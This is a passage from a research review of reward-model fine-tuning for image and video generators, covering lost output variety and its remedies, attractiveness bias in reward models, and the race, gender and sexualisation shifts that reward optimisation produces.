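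Barceló and colleagues tune only the later steps, which avoids the need for a second model but has a similar limitation. Prabhudesai and colleagues argued that training through only the last few steps may not change a picture's content. Leaving the early steps unchanged suits developers who want better texture and lighting, but is less useful for those who want the model to follow instructions more accurately.

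### Rewarding a set of pictures

An ordinary reward model scores each picture separately. If a generator makes the same excellent picture of a doctor a thousand times, every copy gets the same high score. A distribution-level reward scores a set of pictures together, so the thousand copies can score lower than a thousand pictures of different doctors.

*Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) is an early example of rewarding a set of images together, and *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) does the same. Miao and colleagues tuned a generator on a diversity reward alone in 2024, but Liu and colleagues note that this method needs a collection of unbiased images for comparison. A reward for a set is also a single number, and developers need to know how much each picture contributed to it to adjust the model.

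DiverseGRPO solves this by sorting the pictures for a prompt into groups that look alike, according to DreamSim. Each picture then gets a bonus of

√(number of pictures for the prompt / number of pictures in the group)

Suppose a model makes 16 pictures of an elephant, 12 from the front, three from the side and one from above. Each front view gets a bonus of 1.15, each side view gets 2.31 and the view from above gets 4. Training adds a multiple of this bonus to the ordinary score. In one run, a rare side view appeared at training step 720, and the bonus helped the model keep making such pictures and improve them. But a badly distorted elephant would also get a large bonus for being rare, so the ordinary score has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

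The researchers tested the bonus together with their early penalty. With PickScore as the reward, average DreamSim distance was 19 per cent higher than with Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 14 per cent higher for FLUX.1-dev. PickScore was also about 0.3 per cent higher for both, so variety increased without lowering the reward. But they ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, because the penalty made the score rise much more slowly. They also give no DreamSim figure for the base models, so it's unclear how much of the original variety remained.

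*Beyond the Dirac Delta* combines three changes to training in a method called DRIFT. The method generates twice as many pictures as it needs and keeps a group with similar scores, leaving out the extremes, which would otherwise produce the strongest updates. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early denoising steps, so that the model trains on slightly different versions of each request. Finally, it gives every picture a capped bonus that grows with its average DreamSim distance from the others in its group.

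Liu and colleagues tested the first two changes separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At equal reward, keeping similar pictures preserved 9 to 31 per cent more variety than keeping pictures with widely spread scores, depending on the measure. Adding noise to the prompts preserved 3 to 15 per cent more than leaving them unchanged. Adding noise only when generating the final pictures had no noticeable effect. Making the extra pictures and measuring their distances takes additional time.

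They also claim to prove that the bonus doesn't change which model is optimal. Their argument spreads the bonus over the denoising steps so that the amounts should cancel out. But by their own calculation, the amounts over a whole run add up to a reward for the finished picture's distance from the rest of its group. A slightly lower-scoring picture can then become the better choice because it is different, so the optimum does change. If the proof were right, the bonus could slow the collapse, but a model trained to the optimum would end up the same as one trained without the bonus.

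### Rewarding the best example of each kind

A general bonus for variety doesn't specify which differences matter, so a generator could earn it by varying the wallpaper behind the same doctor. Onoda and colleagues use an objective called multi-axis max@K, which starts from a list of categories that developers want to see, such as colours. To score a set of pictures, it takes the highest score any picture gets in each category and adds these together.

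| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Picture 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Picture 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This set scores 1.8. In the simplest version, a picture gets credit for a category only if it has the highest score in that category, and the credit is its lead over the second-highest score. Picture 1 gets 0.2 for red, picture 2 gets 0.1 for green, and picture 3 gets 0.6 for blue. Training therefore reinforces the only blue picture most strongly. If the method added up each picture's three scores first, all three pictures would get 1.0 and training would not favour any of them.

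This objective has a different optimum from the average score. If every picture belongs to exactly one category, the objective adds up the coverage of all the categories, which is 1 − (1 − q)^k for a category with probability q in a set of k pictures. Raising q slightly increases its coverage at the rate

k · (1 − q)^(k − 1)

With five pictures in a set, the rate is about 4.07 for a category with a 5 per cent share and 0.008 for one with an 80 per cent share. A small increase in probability therefore raises the objective about 500 times as much when it goes to the rare category. Without a KL penalty, the best possible model makes all the categories equally often. The benefit depends on scoring pictures as a set, because with only one picture (k = 1) every mixture of categories has the same value.

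Onoda and colleagues first checked this in a simulation with nine categories. The probability of the rarest category rose from 1 per cent to 11 per cent, an equal share. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on seven colour categories, scoring the pixels with a simple rule. To discourage ugly pictures, they multiplied each colour score by PickScore. For each new prompt, they made 12 pictures and took the best score for each colour. These best scores averaged 0.236 for the base model and 0.370 after training. Ordinary GRPO, which scored each picture separately on the same colours, reached only 0.227.

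Onoda and colleagues also applied the method to the apparent race and gender of people in pictures. Their Fairness Score, which is 1 when all the categories are equally common, rose by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev. They report that the method preserved image quality and the match with the prompt.

The method requires developers to list the categories and have a reliable way of scoring them. It doesn't preserve variety in categories that nobody listed, and it can introduce a skew. If a base model draws smiling doctors 80 per cent of the time and developers list smiling and serious doctors as categories, training pushes each share towards 50 per cent, whether or not users want that.

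### Several remedies in one test

The researchers who proposed each remedy also tested it, and they used different measures. DivGenBench measures faces, styles, layouts and tones, *DiverseGRPO* relies mainly on DreamSim and on distances from the base model's pictures, and Onoda and colleagues count categories. Even figures from the same measure may not be comparable. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore by GRPO without a KL penalty, *DiverseGRPO* reports an average DreamSim distance of 0.128, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports 0.376. The prompts and the exact formula probably differ.

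*Beyond the Dirac Delta* compares several remedies under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues made 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts with each model, using the same seeds. They measured DreamSim and CLIP distances, the Vendi score, and recall, which estimates how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covers. GARDO, one of the remedies, applies its KL penalty selectively and gives more weight to varied pictures. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore, with the reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

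| Model | DreamSim | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.000 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 43.1 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.127 | 42.6 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.172 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

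GRPO halved the Vendi score and left the model covering about 7 per cent of its original range. All three remedies produced more variety than GRPO and a higher reward. DRIFT did best in every column, but it is the researchers' own method, and its training rewards DreamSim distance directly. It preserved 34 per cent of the variety that GRPO lost as measured by DreamSim, and 11 to 23 per cent by the other three measures. The gap is wider for Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 52 per cent by DreamSim and 12 to 20 per cent by the others. Training a model to increase one measure of variety evidently raises that measure more than the rest.

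The table also includes a rival group's partial check of DiverseGRPO. Its DreamSim distance is 17 per cent above GRPO's, close to the 19 per cent its own researchers reported for the same generator and reward model. When Liu and colleagues used HPS v2 as the reward, the DreamSim advantage shrank to 5 per cent, and the Vendi score fell below GRPO's, from 33.8 to 31.5. The DiverseGRPO researchers had tested a newer version, HPS v3, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they show that the benefit depends on the reward model.

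### Is lost variety the price of a higher score?

Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Liu and colleagues call it an inherent "curse" of this kind of training and say it would occur even with a perfect reward model. Chen and colleagues mainly blame the reward model's biases. The DiverseGRPO researchers blame both an objective that scores pictures one at a time and a penalty that is weakest where variety is most at risk.

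The KL solution is the distribution closest to the base model's among all those with the same average score, so no method can reach that score without moving at least that far from the base model. But moving away can also increase variety, if raters prefer a type of picture that the base model rarely produces.

How much variety is lost also depends on which features raise the score. Suppose half of the base model's pictures of doctors show them smiling, the other half show them serious, and half of each group is sharp. A sharp picture scores 1 point more than a blurred one, and a smile adds 0.2. Making every picture sharp raises the average score by 0.5 and leaves the share of smiling doctors unchanged. Making every doctor smile as well adds only another 0.1. Developers could therefore get five sixths of the possible gain without losing any variety in expression, but getting the last sixth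 would eliminate the serious doctors.

This may explain why there is evidence for both positions. As with the malformed hands, a good method can remove defects with little loss of variety, but once defects are rare, further improvement reduces variety more. A method can also seem to avoid the trade-off because its developers stopped training sooner.

The experiments show that at least some of the loss of variety is avoidable, because some methods keep more variety than common ones without scoring lower. D2-Align kept more variety than Flow-GRPO at the same HPS v2.1 score. LOOP beat PPO on both reward and variety, and DRIFT, GARDO and DiverseGRPO beat GRPO on both when PickScore was the reward. There is much less evidence that all of the loss is avoidable. Every tuned model in the table from *Beyond the Dirac Delta* falls far below the base model on all four measures of variety. D2-Align exceeds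 the base model on DivGenBench, but that benchmark mostly tests whether a model follows different requests, and its only measure of variety among pictures of the same prompt covers only the positions of objects.

Changing the training objective can remove the pressure to make similar images, as max@K does for the categories on its list. With max@K, a model that draws only red things can't get the best score, however good they look. For variety that is hard to list, such as the differences between faces, researchers still depend on general measures like DreamSim. Training on those has so far preserved only part of the variety that would otherwise be lost.

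The reward score may also overstate how much quality a model gives up to keep its images varied. D2-Align's HPS v2.1 score was lower than Flow-GRPO's, 0.343 against 0.367, yet people chose its pictures more often than those of any other model in the comparison.

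## Why do the faces become more attractive?

People tend to rate a picture higher when the face in it is attractive. Reward models learn this tendency from people's choices, and generators tuned on those reward models then draw more attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested raters, reward models and generators in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, and their evidence is strongest for the reward models.

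Psychologists have long known of a halo effect, in which people assume that someone with an attractive face has other good qualities. According to *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people with attractive faces earn more, and others judge them more competent and trustworthy. Mannering and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect extends to judgments of a picture's quality.

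### Ranking faces

The study used answers from 47 of the 51 people recruited online. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Two faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a face generator, but participants believed that AI had generated all of them. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, they all rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

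The main analysis used only the real photographs, so that flaws in the generated faces couldn't affect it. For each set, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences for each participant. If attractiveness didn't affect the rankings, these averages would scatter around zero. They tended to be positive under both instructions, with p-values of 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference. Even participants told to judge technical quality therefore favoured the faces they found attractive. Faces they found trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

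The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings may have influenced the ratings. Flattering light can also make both the celebrity and the photograph look better. None of the real photographs had the collection's "blurry" label, but they could still have differed in quality in smaller ways.

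### What the raters were asked

The link between looks and rank was stronger under the "aesthetic preference" instruction (p = 0.028, from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction). A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that the instruction's wording matters is therefore weaker than the evidence for the bias.

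Raters for the three public datasets received different instructions. The instruction in the Pick-a-Pic application was "Click the image you personally prefer", which let users choose by their own criteria.

For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Annotators were to rank a more appealing picture with better fidelity first, even if another picture followed the prompt more closely. They were to decide by the prompt only when two pictures were about equally appealing. In one example from the guidance, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears ranks above a blurred and distorted alternative.

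ImageReward's instructions put less weight on taste. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity means objects have the right shape and features, so a unicorn should have one horn. But beauty still counted, because the instructions described the top fidelity grade as "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures". The annotators scored each picture from 1 to 7, and the software rejected any later ranking that contradicted the scores.

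Mannering and colleagues suggest that scoring each picture first may have focused ImageReward's annotators on quality and made them take more time. In their own experiment, participants who took longer showed less bias, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

### A simulated leaderboard

Developers often cite their models' positions on leaderboards such as LMArena, which turn visitors' votes into Elo ratings. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard using their participants' rankings. They treated less attractive real photographs and more attractive generated faces as two competing models, each starting at 1500 points. Over 10,000 runs with the comparisons in random order, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. Qwen-Image-2.0, by comparison, gained 78 points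 from reinforcement learning.

When the researchers instead paired more attractive real photographs with less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points, but the average difference in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points on the 100-point scale compared with 34. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead if both groups were equally attractive. This rough estimate suggests that participants didn't see the real photographs as better pictures. The simulation therefore gives little support to the idea that attractiveness outweighed a visible advantage in the real photographs' quality.

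The researchers give a standard error of 0.6 points, but this reflects only the random order of the comparisons. A different group of 47 people might produce a different lead. Real leaderboards also include landscapes, posters and many other subjects. If one comparison in five involved faces like these and the rest were evenly matched, the 124-point lead would shrink to about 24. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, and don't claim to have measured how much any existing leaderboard is distorted.

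### From raters to reward models

To test reward models, the researchers edited 100 CelebA-HQ portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can strengthen or weaken one feature of a face. They edited 40 features, including attractiveness, youth and hair colour, at four random strengths each, which produced 16,000 pictures. Each model scored every picture together with the caption "a photo of a face". The researchers calculated the correlation between the score and the strength of each edit. The correlation is 1 or −1 when the two follow a straight line exactly, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

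| Scoring model | Correlation with attractiveness | Feature with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPS v3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | 0.31 at most | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | 0.27 at most | Heavy make-up (−0.33) |

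The edit accounts for about 46 per cent of the variation in HPS v2.1's scores and 9 per cent of the variation in ImageReward's (the squares of the correlations). The last two models are controls, and attractiveness was not among the five features most closely correlated with their scores. CLIP is an especially useful comparison because PickScore and HPS v2 began as versions of it. Their greater tendency to score attractive faces highly probably comes from their later training on human choices.

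ImageReward's low correlation is consistent with its instructions having reduced the bias, but doesn't prove that they did. The project also used different annotators, prompts and pictures, and built its model on BLIP rather than CLIP. Any of these differences could have helped lower the correlation.

The correlation with attractiveness generally fell when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture, but it disappeared only for ImageReward. When the caption is only "a photo of a face", a reward model has little to score except the face and the quality of the image.

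Editing a face to look more attractive may also have changed its age, its make-up or the quality of the image. Mannering and colleagues therefore tested HPS v3, whose training data included real photographs, on two collections of unedited portraits. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both. They also fitted a LASSO regression, which drops weaker predictors as its penalty increases. Attractiveness remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while every other feature had dropped out by 0.25. This made attractiveness the best single predictor of the score, and the other features added comparatively little.

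In one example, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, to generate an attractive face. They then blurred the picture and used GPT-Image-2, from 2026, to restore it as an unattractive face. The older picture had misshapen irises and odd teeth, while the newer one had no obvious flaws. All four reward models they tried still scored the older picture higher. PickScore gave it 20.52 and the newer one 20.03, which its formula converts to a 62 per cent chance that a person would prefer the older picture.

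### The taste of the LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor learned from human ratings, although Mannering and colleagues describe it as a model that didn't learn from human preferences. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced these ratings to three collections. The largest contains 255,530 photographs from an online photography competition. Another contains 146,372 generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the third contains 26,730 images from the web rated by 18 people. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone and chose its design and mix of data partly by his own taste.

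Human ratings therefore don't always produce a model that strongly favours attractive faces. The kind of pictures people rate and the question they answer probably matter too. The predictor also seems to reflect different tastes from those of people who use image generators, since Kirstain and colleagues found that it predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices no better than random guessing.

But the predictor has other biases, which can affect a generator before preference fine-tuning begins, because developers used it to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues examined about 1.2 billion images selected by the predictor and compared those scoring at least 6.5 with the rest. Captions mentioning women were more common among the high-scoring images than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common.

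The edited portraits suggest that the predictor might score a woman higher than a man in an otherwise identical picture, which captions can't show because the pictures they describe may differ in other ways. Its scores rose with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with moustaches. The developers of the generator FLUX.1 Krea, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), also found the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures".

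Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor gives high scores to a similarly narrow range of art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored at least 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no African, Islamic or ancient Egyptian art. In a collection of mostly modern paintings, 208 of 214 works by the French cityscape painter Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, compared with one of Picasso's 762. Photographs make up about 60 per cent of the predictor's training images, which may explain why it scores realistic art higher.

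A base model trained on images selected this way may already produce more women and more softly lit portraits than it otherwise would. A measurement of only the effect of preference fine-tuning would miss that skew.

### From reward models to generators

Mannering and colleagues tuned two generators by reward backpropagation, using AlignProp to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1 and DRaFT to tune a small face generator on PickScore. After each of three passes through the training data, they made 5,000 pictures and used another network to estimate the attractiveness of the faces from 0 to 1. The average estimate rose during training for both generators. The spread of the estimates also narrowed, partly because they were approaching the top of the scale.

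In the simulated leaderboard, the more attractive faces won 67 per cent of the time. By the KL-penalty formula with β at 0.1, a preference that strong would raise the preferred type of face from half of the output to more than 99 per cent. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose those faces for their difference in attractiveness.

Some of the measured rise may come from better drawing. Sample images from both runs show fewer flaws after tuning, and a face with normal eyes and teeth generally looks more attractive than a distorted one. The network that estimated attractiveness was trained on ratings of real photographs, and its yes-or-no outputs matched people's labels for 81 per cent of similar photographs. It may be less accurate on malformed faces, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 often draws.

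The researchers generated 1,000 faces with the small generator before and after tuning, using the same starting noise, and labelled them with a classifier. The tuned model's faces tended to be younger and were more often female, and some changed apparent race. Better drawing can't easily explain these changes. The classifier could have labelled faces as younger because their skin was smoother, but smoother skin is less likely to explain the change in gender.

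Neither experiment compared the result with tuning on a reward model that had no attractiveness bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison, but for gender bias in a video generator. The researchers trained one reward model to prefer men and another to prefer women, then used each to tune the same base model. The measured gender bias of the videos shifted towards the gender the reward model preferred. This makes it more plausible that a bias towards attractive faces would also carry over from a reward model to a generator.

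The generators in the attractiveness experiments are also old or small. Mannering and colleagues checked 18 open models listed on LMArena in August 2026 and found that ten had gone through preference fine-tuning, three had not, and five had unclear documentation. They didn't compare any of the ten with its base model, so the size of the effect in current generators is unknown.

### Asking for an unattractive face

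The largest change came from noise optimisation. The researchers asked PixArt-α, a 2023 generator, for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise each picture's HPS v2.1 score over 20 steps. Across 5,000 pictures, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, while the average HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. With a second generator, SDXL-Turbo, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

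The optimisation produced the opposite of what the prompt asked for, even though HPS v2.1 takes the prompt into account and a higher score should have meant a closer match to it. In a smaller test, the researchers gave PixArt-α prompts for an unattractive face, an attractive face and simply a face. After 50 steps, nearly all the faces from all three prompts looked very attractive.

Of the 300 faces in that test, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all those that changed became younger. Noise optimisation leaves the weights unchanged, so PixArt-α could still draw unattractive faces. The experiment shows that HPS v2.1 gives a higher score to a face that doesn't match the prompt. A generator tuned on it might also learn to override the prompt, but the researchers didn't give this prompt to their tuned models. They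 ran the experiment only with HPS v2.1, which had the strongest attractiveness bias of the reward models they tested.

### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting the reward model's scores instead of retraining it. They estimate how attractive the face in each picture is and adjust the score S accordingly:

corrected score = S + b₀ · attractiveness + b₁

They choose b₀ and b₁ to minimise

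squared change in the scores + λ · mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

For example, suppose one picture of a doctor has a score of 6.0 and an estimated attractiveness of 0.9, and another has a score of 5.8 and an estimated attractiveness of 0.2. If b₀ is −0.4, the correction lowers the first score by 0.36 to 5.64 and the second by 0.08 to 5.72, so the second picture now scores higher. The constant b₁ shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect their order.

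The researchers tried this on 10,000 pictures from each of five generators, using 1,000 to set b₀ and b₁ and the other 9,000 to test the correction. For HPS v3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across the four reward models and five generators, correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 afterwards. The uncorrected correlations are mostly well below those for the edited portraits, probably because ordinary pictures differ in many other ways that affect the score.

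The correction can also remove information that a reward model should keep. A badly distorted face is usually less attractive, so correcting for attractiveness may raise its score relative to a well-drawn one. The formula ignores the prompt, too. Mannering and colleagues want the score to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt specifies it, and they tested the correction only on prompts that didn't. When a user asks for an unattractive face, the score should fall as attractiveness rises, and making the two independent wouldn't achieve that.

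Using the corrected score for training could create further problems. Mannering and colleagues set b₀ and b₁ separately for each generator, so values that suit the base model may become wrong as tuning changes its pictures. The generator could also learn to exploit errors in the attractiveness estimate, for example by drawing conventionally beautiful faces with some detail that lowers the estimate. Mannering and colleagues applied the correction only to finished pictures. To find out whether it works in training, researchers would have to tune the same generator with the original and corrected scores, then have people compare the faces and picture quality.

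## What happens to race, gender and sexualisation?

Optimising a picture for a higher reward-model score can change the apparent race or gender of the people in it and how much clothing they wear. The direction of the change depends on the reward model. Optimising for PickScore made pictures of women more sexual, while optimising for ImageReward or HPS made many Black, Asian and Latino people look White. Two versions of HPS pushed a video generator in opposite directions on gender. Most of this evidence comes from studies of reward models and noise optimisation, and very little comes from comparing image generators before and after fine-tuning.

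### Sexualised pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues prompted three fast generators for full-body photos of people. Every prompt named a gender, and most also named a race, an everyday activity or both, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They then raised each picture's score with ReNO, the noise-optimisation method. An automatic classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers flagged everything above the lowest level.

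PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin other than the face, measured as a share of the visible person, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest overall effect of any reward model on both measures. It raised the flagged share by 25 points in the generator PixArt-α. ImageReward and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor also affected women more than men in at least one generator, SD-Turbo.

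Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers may flag some people's bodies more readily than others. The skin measure doesn't depend on any judgement about what is sexual, so its agreement with the classifier strengthens the result. Sample pictures also show people wearing less and taking up sexualised poses, although the prompts mention neither.

The study doesn't establish why PickScore had the largest effect. PickScore's training data came from volunteers who chose pictures they liked, whereas ImageReward's annotators also had to assess harmlessness. That difference could have contributed, but nobody has tested it.

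*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that judge pictures, offers some evidence that the problem predates training on human preferences. It pairs nude images with copies in which an editing model has painted clothes over the nudity, and violent or disgusting pictures with milder ones. Excluding ties, PickScore gave the higher score to the safer picture 42 per cent of the time, HPS v2.1 41 per cent, ImageReward 39 per cent and CLIP 33 per cent. All four therefore gave the higher score to the unsafe picture more often. CLIP, which was not trained on human preferences, did worst.

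The test does put the safer pictures at a disadvantage. Adding clothes to a picture can leave visible flaws, and some captions described the nudity in artistic language, so the unsafe picture matched them better. A reward model could score the unsafe picture higher for either reason without favouring nudity.

### Faces that come to look White

To study race, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but didn't mention race or gender. The generators rarely drew varied people for these prompts, so the researchers had to search for starting noise that led to more variety.

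The search used three reference pictures for each combination of race, gender and occupation. It adjusted the noise for 200 rounds with a prompt that named the gender, such as "photo of a female doctor", then for another 200 with the neutral prompt.

After ReNO raised the HPS score, 89.2 per cent of the people first labelled Asian, Black or Latino were labelled White. The figure was 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP. People first labelled White were nearly always still labelled White. More than 39 per cent of the women came to look like men with ImageReward, and more than 26 per cent did with CLIP.

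ImageReward isn't based on CLIP but still produced the second-largest drift, so using CLIP to label the pictures can't be the whole explanation.

### Is the drift only a return to the default?

For the prompt "photo of a doctor", these generators normally draw a White person, and only unusual starting noise, found by the search, produced anyone else. Almost any change to that noise might bring back a White doctor, regardless of which images the reward model scores highly.

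In the control runs that lowered the score, most of the people who weren't White at the start kept their labels. With HPS and ImageReward, some people from other groups were relabelled Black. Disturbance alone therefore can't explain the drift towards White people, because it should have caused the same drift in these runs. ReNO's term for keeping the noise close to ordinary random noise can't explain the difference either, because it acts the same way in both sets of runs.

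The reversed runs therefore rule out only the simplest version of the objection. A reward model with no preference about race could still produce the same pattern if pictures from the searched noise are slightly worse than the generator's usual output, which mostly shows White people. Raising a quality score would then move the pictures back towards the usual output, and lowering it would move them further away. Lowering the score may also damage or darken the pictures, which would make the labels less reliable.

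A better test would start from pictures of Asian, Black and Latino people that the generator had produced without a search. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered this but judged it inefficient because such pictures were rare. Their percentages apply only to the pictures they found by searching. If a generator draws 20 people who aren't White in every 100 pictures, optimising with HPS wouldn't necessarily turn 18 of them White.

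### Scores for matched pictures

To keep a generator's defaults from affecting the scores, Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of counterfactual images, in which the people differ mainly in race and gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. The order stayed the same for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so these models weren't simply linking White people with praise. Noise optimisation with these two models also produced the most drift towards White people, which makes a real racial preference more likely.

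Other reward models showed different patterns. CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked White people higher than Black people for positive descriptions and lower for negative ones, which amounts to a stereotype about character.

On average across the reward models, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps in score named an occupation. These gaps partly matched employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Images of women tended to score higher for jobs that mostly women do, such as nursing, and images of men for jobs that mostly men do. But men also outscored women in a substantial number of jobs with a female majority, while women didn't outscore men in jobs with a male majority.

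CLIP showed the pattern too, so at least part of it probably comes from captioned pictures on the web. A model trained on many pictures of female nurses may score a picture as a closer match for the word "nurse" if it shows a woman's face. Human preferences could add to this, but these results don't separate the two sources.

Such scores could push images of each job further towards its more common gender. Under the KL-penalty formula with β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.20 in favour of that gender would raise the share of women from 80 to 97 per cent among nurses and lower it from 20 to 3 per cent among engineers.

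### From people's choices to tuned videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* traces gender and ethnicity from preference datasets through reward models to a tuned video generator. The datasets and reward models, however, are the ones used for images. The prompts cover 42 activities, such as baking, fishing and reading. Some refer only to "a person", and others to a member of one of seven ethnic groups.

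The researchers first looked for comparisons in which people had chosen between a man and a woman doing the same thing. In HPDv2, people more often chose the man in 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they more often chose the woman in 11 of 18. If each activity were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 8 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about 48 per cent. The evidence that Pick-a-Pic's users preferred women is therefore weak.

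White people accounted for 43 per cent of the ethnicity preferences in HPDv2 and 40 per cent in Pick-a-Pic. The researchers read this as a strong preference for White people. But if about 40 per cent of the people in the rejected pictures were also White, the figures would reflect only how often White people appeared in the data.

The researchers used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, then scored them with the reward models using prompts that didn't mention gender. They also tuned a video generator on each reward model for 200 steps by reward backpropagation and made ten videos per prompt. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, labelled each person's apparent gender and ethnicity by vote. On a sample of 400 videos, these labels correlated with people's labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for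 ethnicity.

The table gives the gender results. Gaps are in standard deviations of the reward model's scores, and a positive gap means men scored higher than women. The shares of men are converted from the paper's gender score, which runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

| Reward model used for tuning | Gap in scores | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | 0.60 | 96% |
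| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

All three changes are statistically significant, and each goes in the direction of the reward model's gap, but the sizes of the changes don't match the sizes of the gaps. HPS v2.0 multiplied the odds of a man by about 2.4. Under the KL-penalty formula, a gap one-sixth as large would change the odds by a factor of only about 1.15 at the same β, but HPS v2.1 changed them by a factor of 5.8. Its gap was also close to CLIP's, at −0.07.

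Part of the mismatch may come from the units, because the researchers standardised each reward model's scores separately. HPS v2.1 and PickScore may also favour women indirectly, because both strongly favour attractive faces. In experiments by Mannering and colleagues, noise optimisation for HPS v2.1 turned many men into women. If the video generator could produce attractive women more easily than attractive men, tuning for attractiveness would lead to more women, though the study didn't test this.

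### Two released video models

*From Preferences to Prejudice* also compares two released video models with the models they came from. InstructVideo, which its developers tuned on HPS v2.0, drew men 76 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent before tuning. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

In T2V-Turbo, the share of men rose from 88 to 92 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Its developers used HPS v2.1, the same reward model that cut the share from 90 to 61 per cent in the researchers' own run.

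T2V-Turbo's developers combined HPS v2.1 with two models that score how well a video matches its text, which may have outweighed it. They also distilled the generator, which means training a faster version to imitate the original. The base model in the table above is a distilled version of the same generator without preference tuning, and it already drew men 90 per cent of the time. Distillation could therefore explain more than half of the rise. When developers combine several rewards, testing one of them isn't enough to predict which way the output will move.

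### Did the videos become less White?

The researchers report that tuning on either version of HPS reduced the over-representation of White people. Their score is each group's actual share minus an equal share, which should be about 14 per cent with seven groups.

But the published scores for each model add up to zero, so the equal share must depend on how many groups appeared in that model's videos. Four groups appeared in the base model's videos, making the equal share 25 per cent. Only two appeared after tuning on HPS, which raised it to 50 per cent. Adding the equal share back to each score gives the group's actual share.

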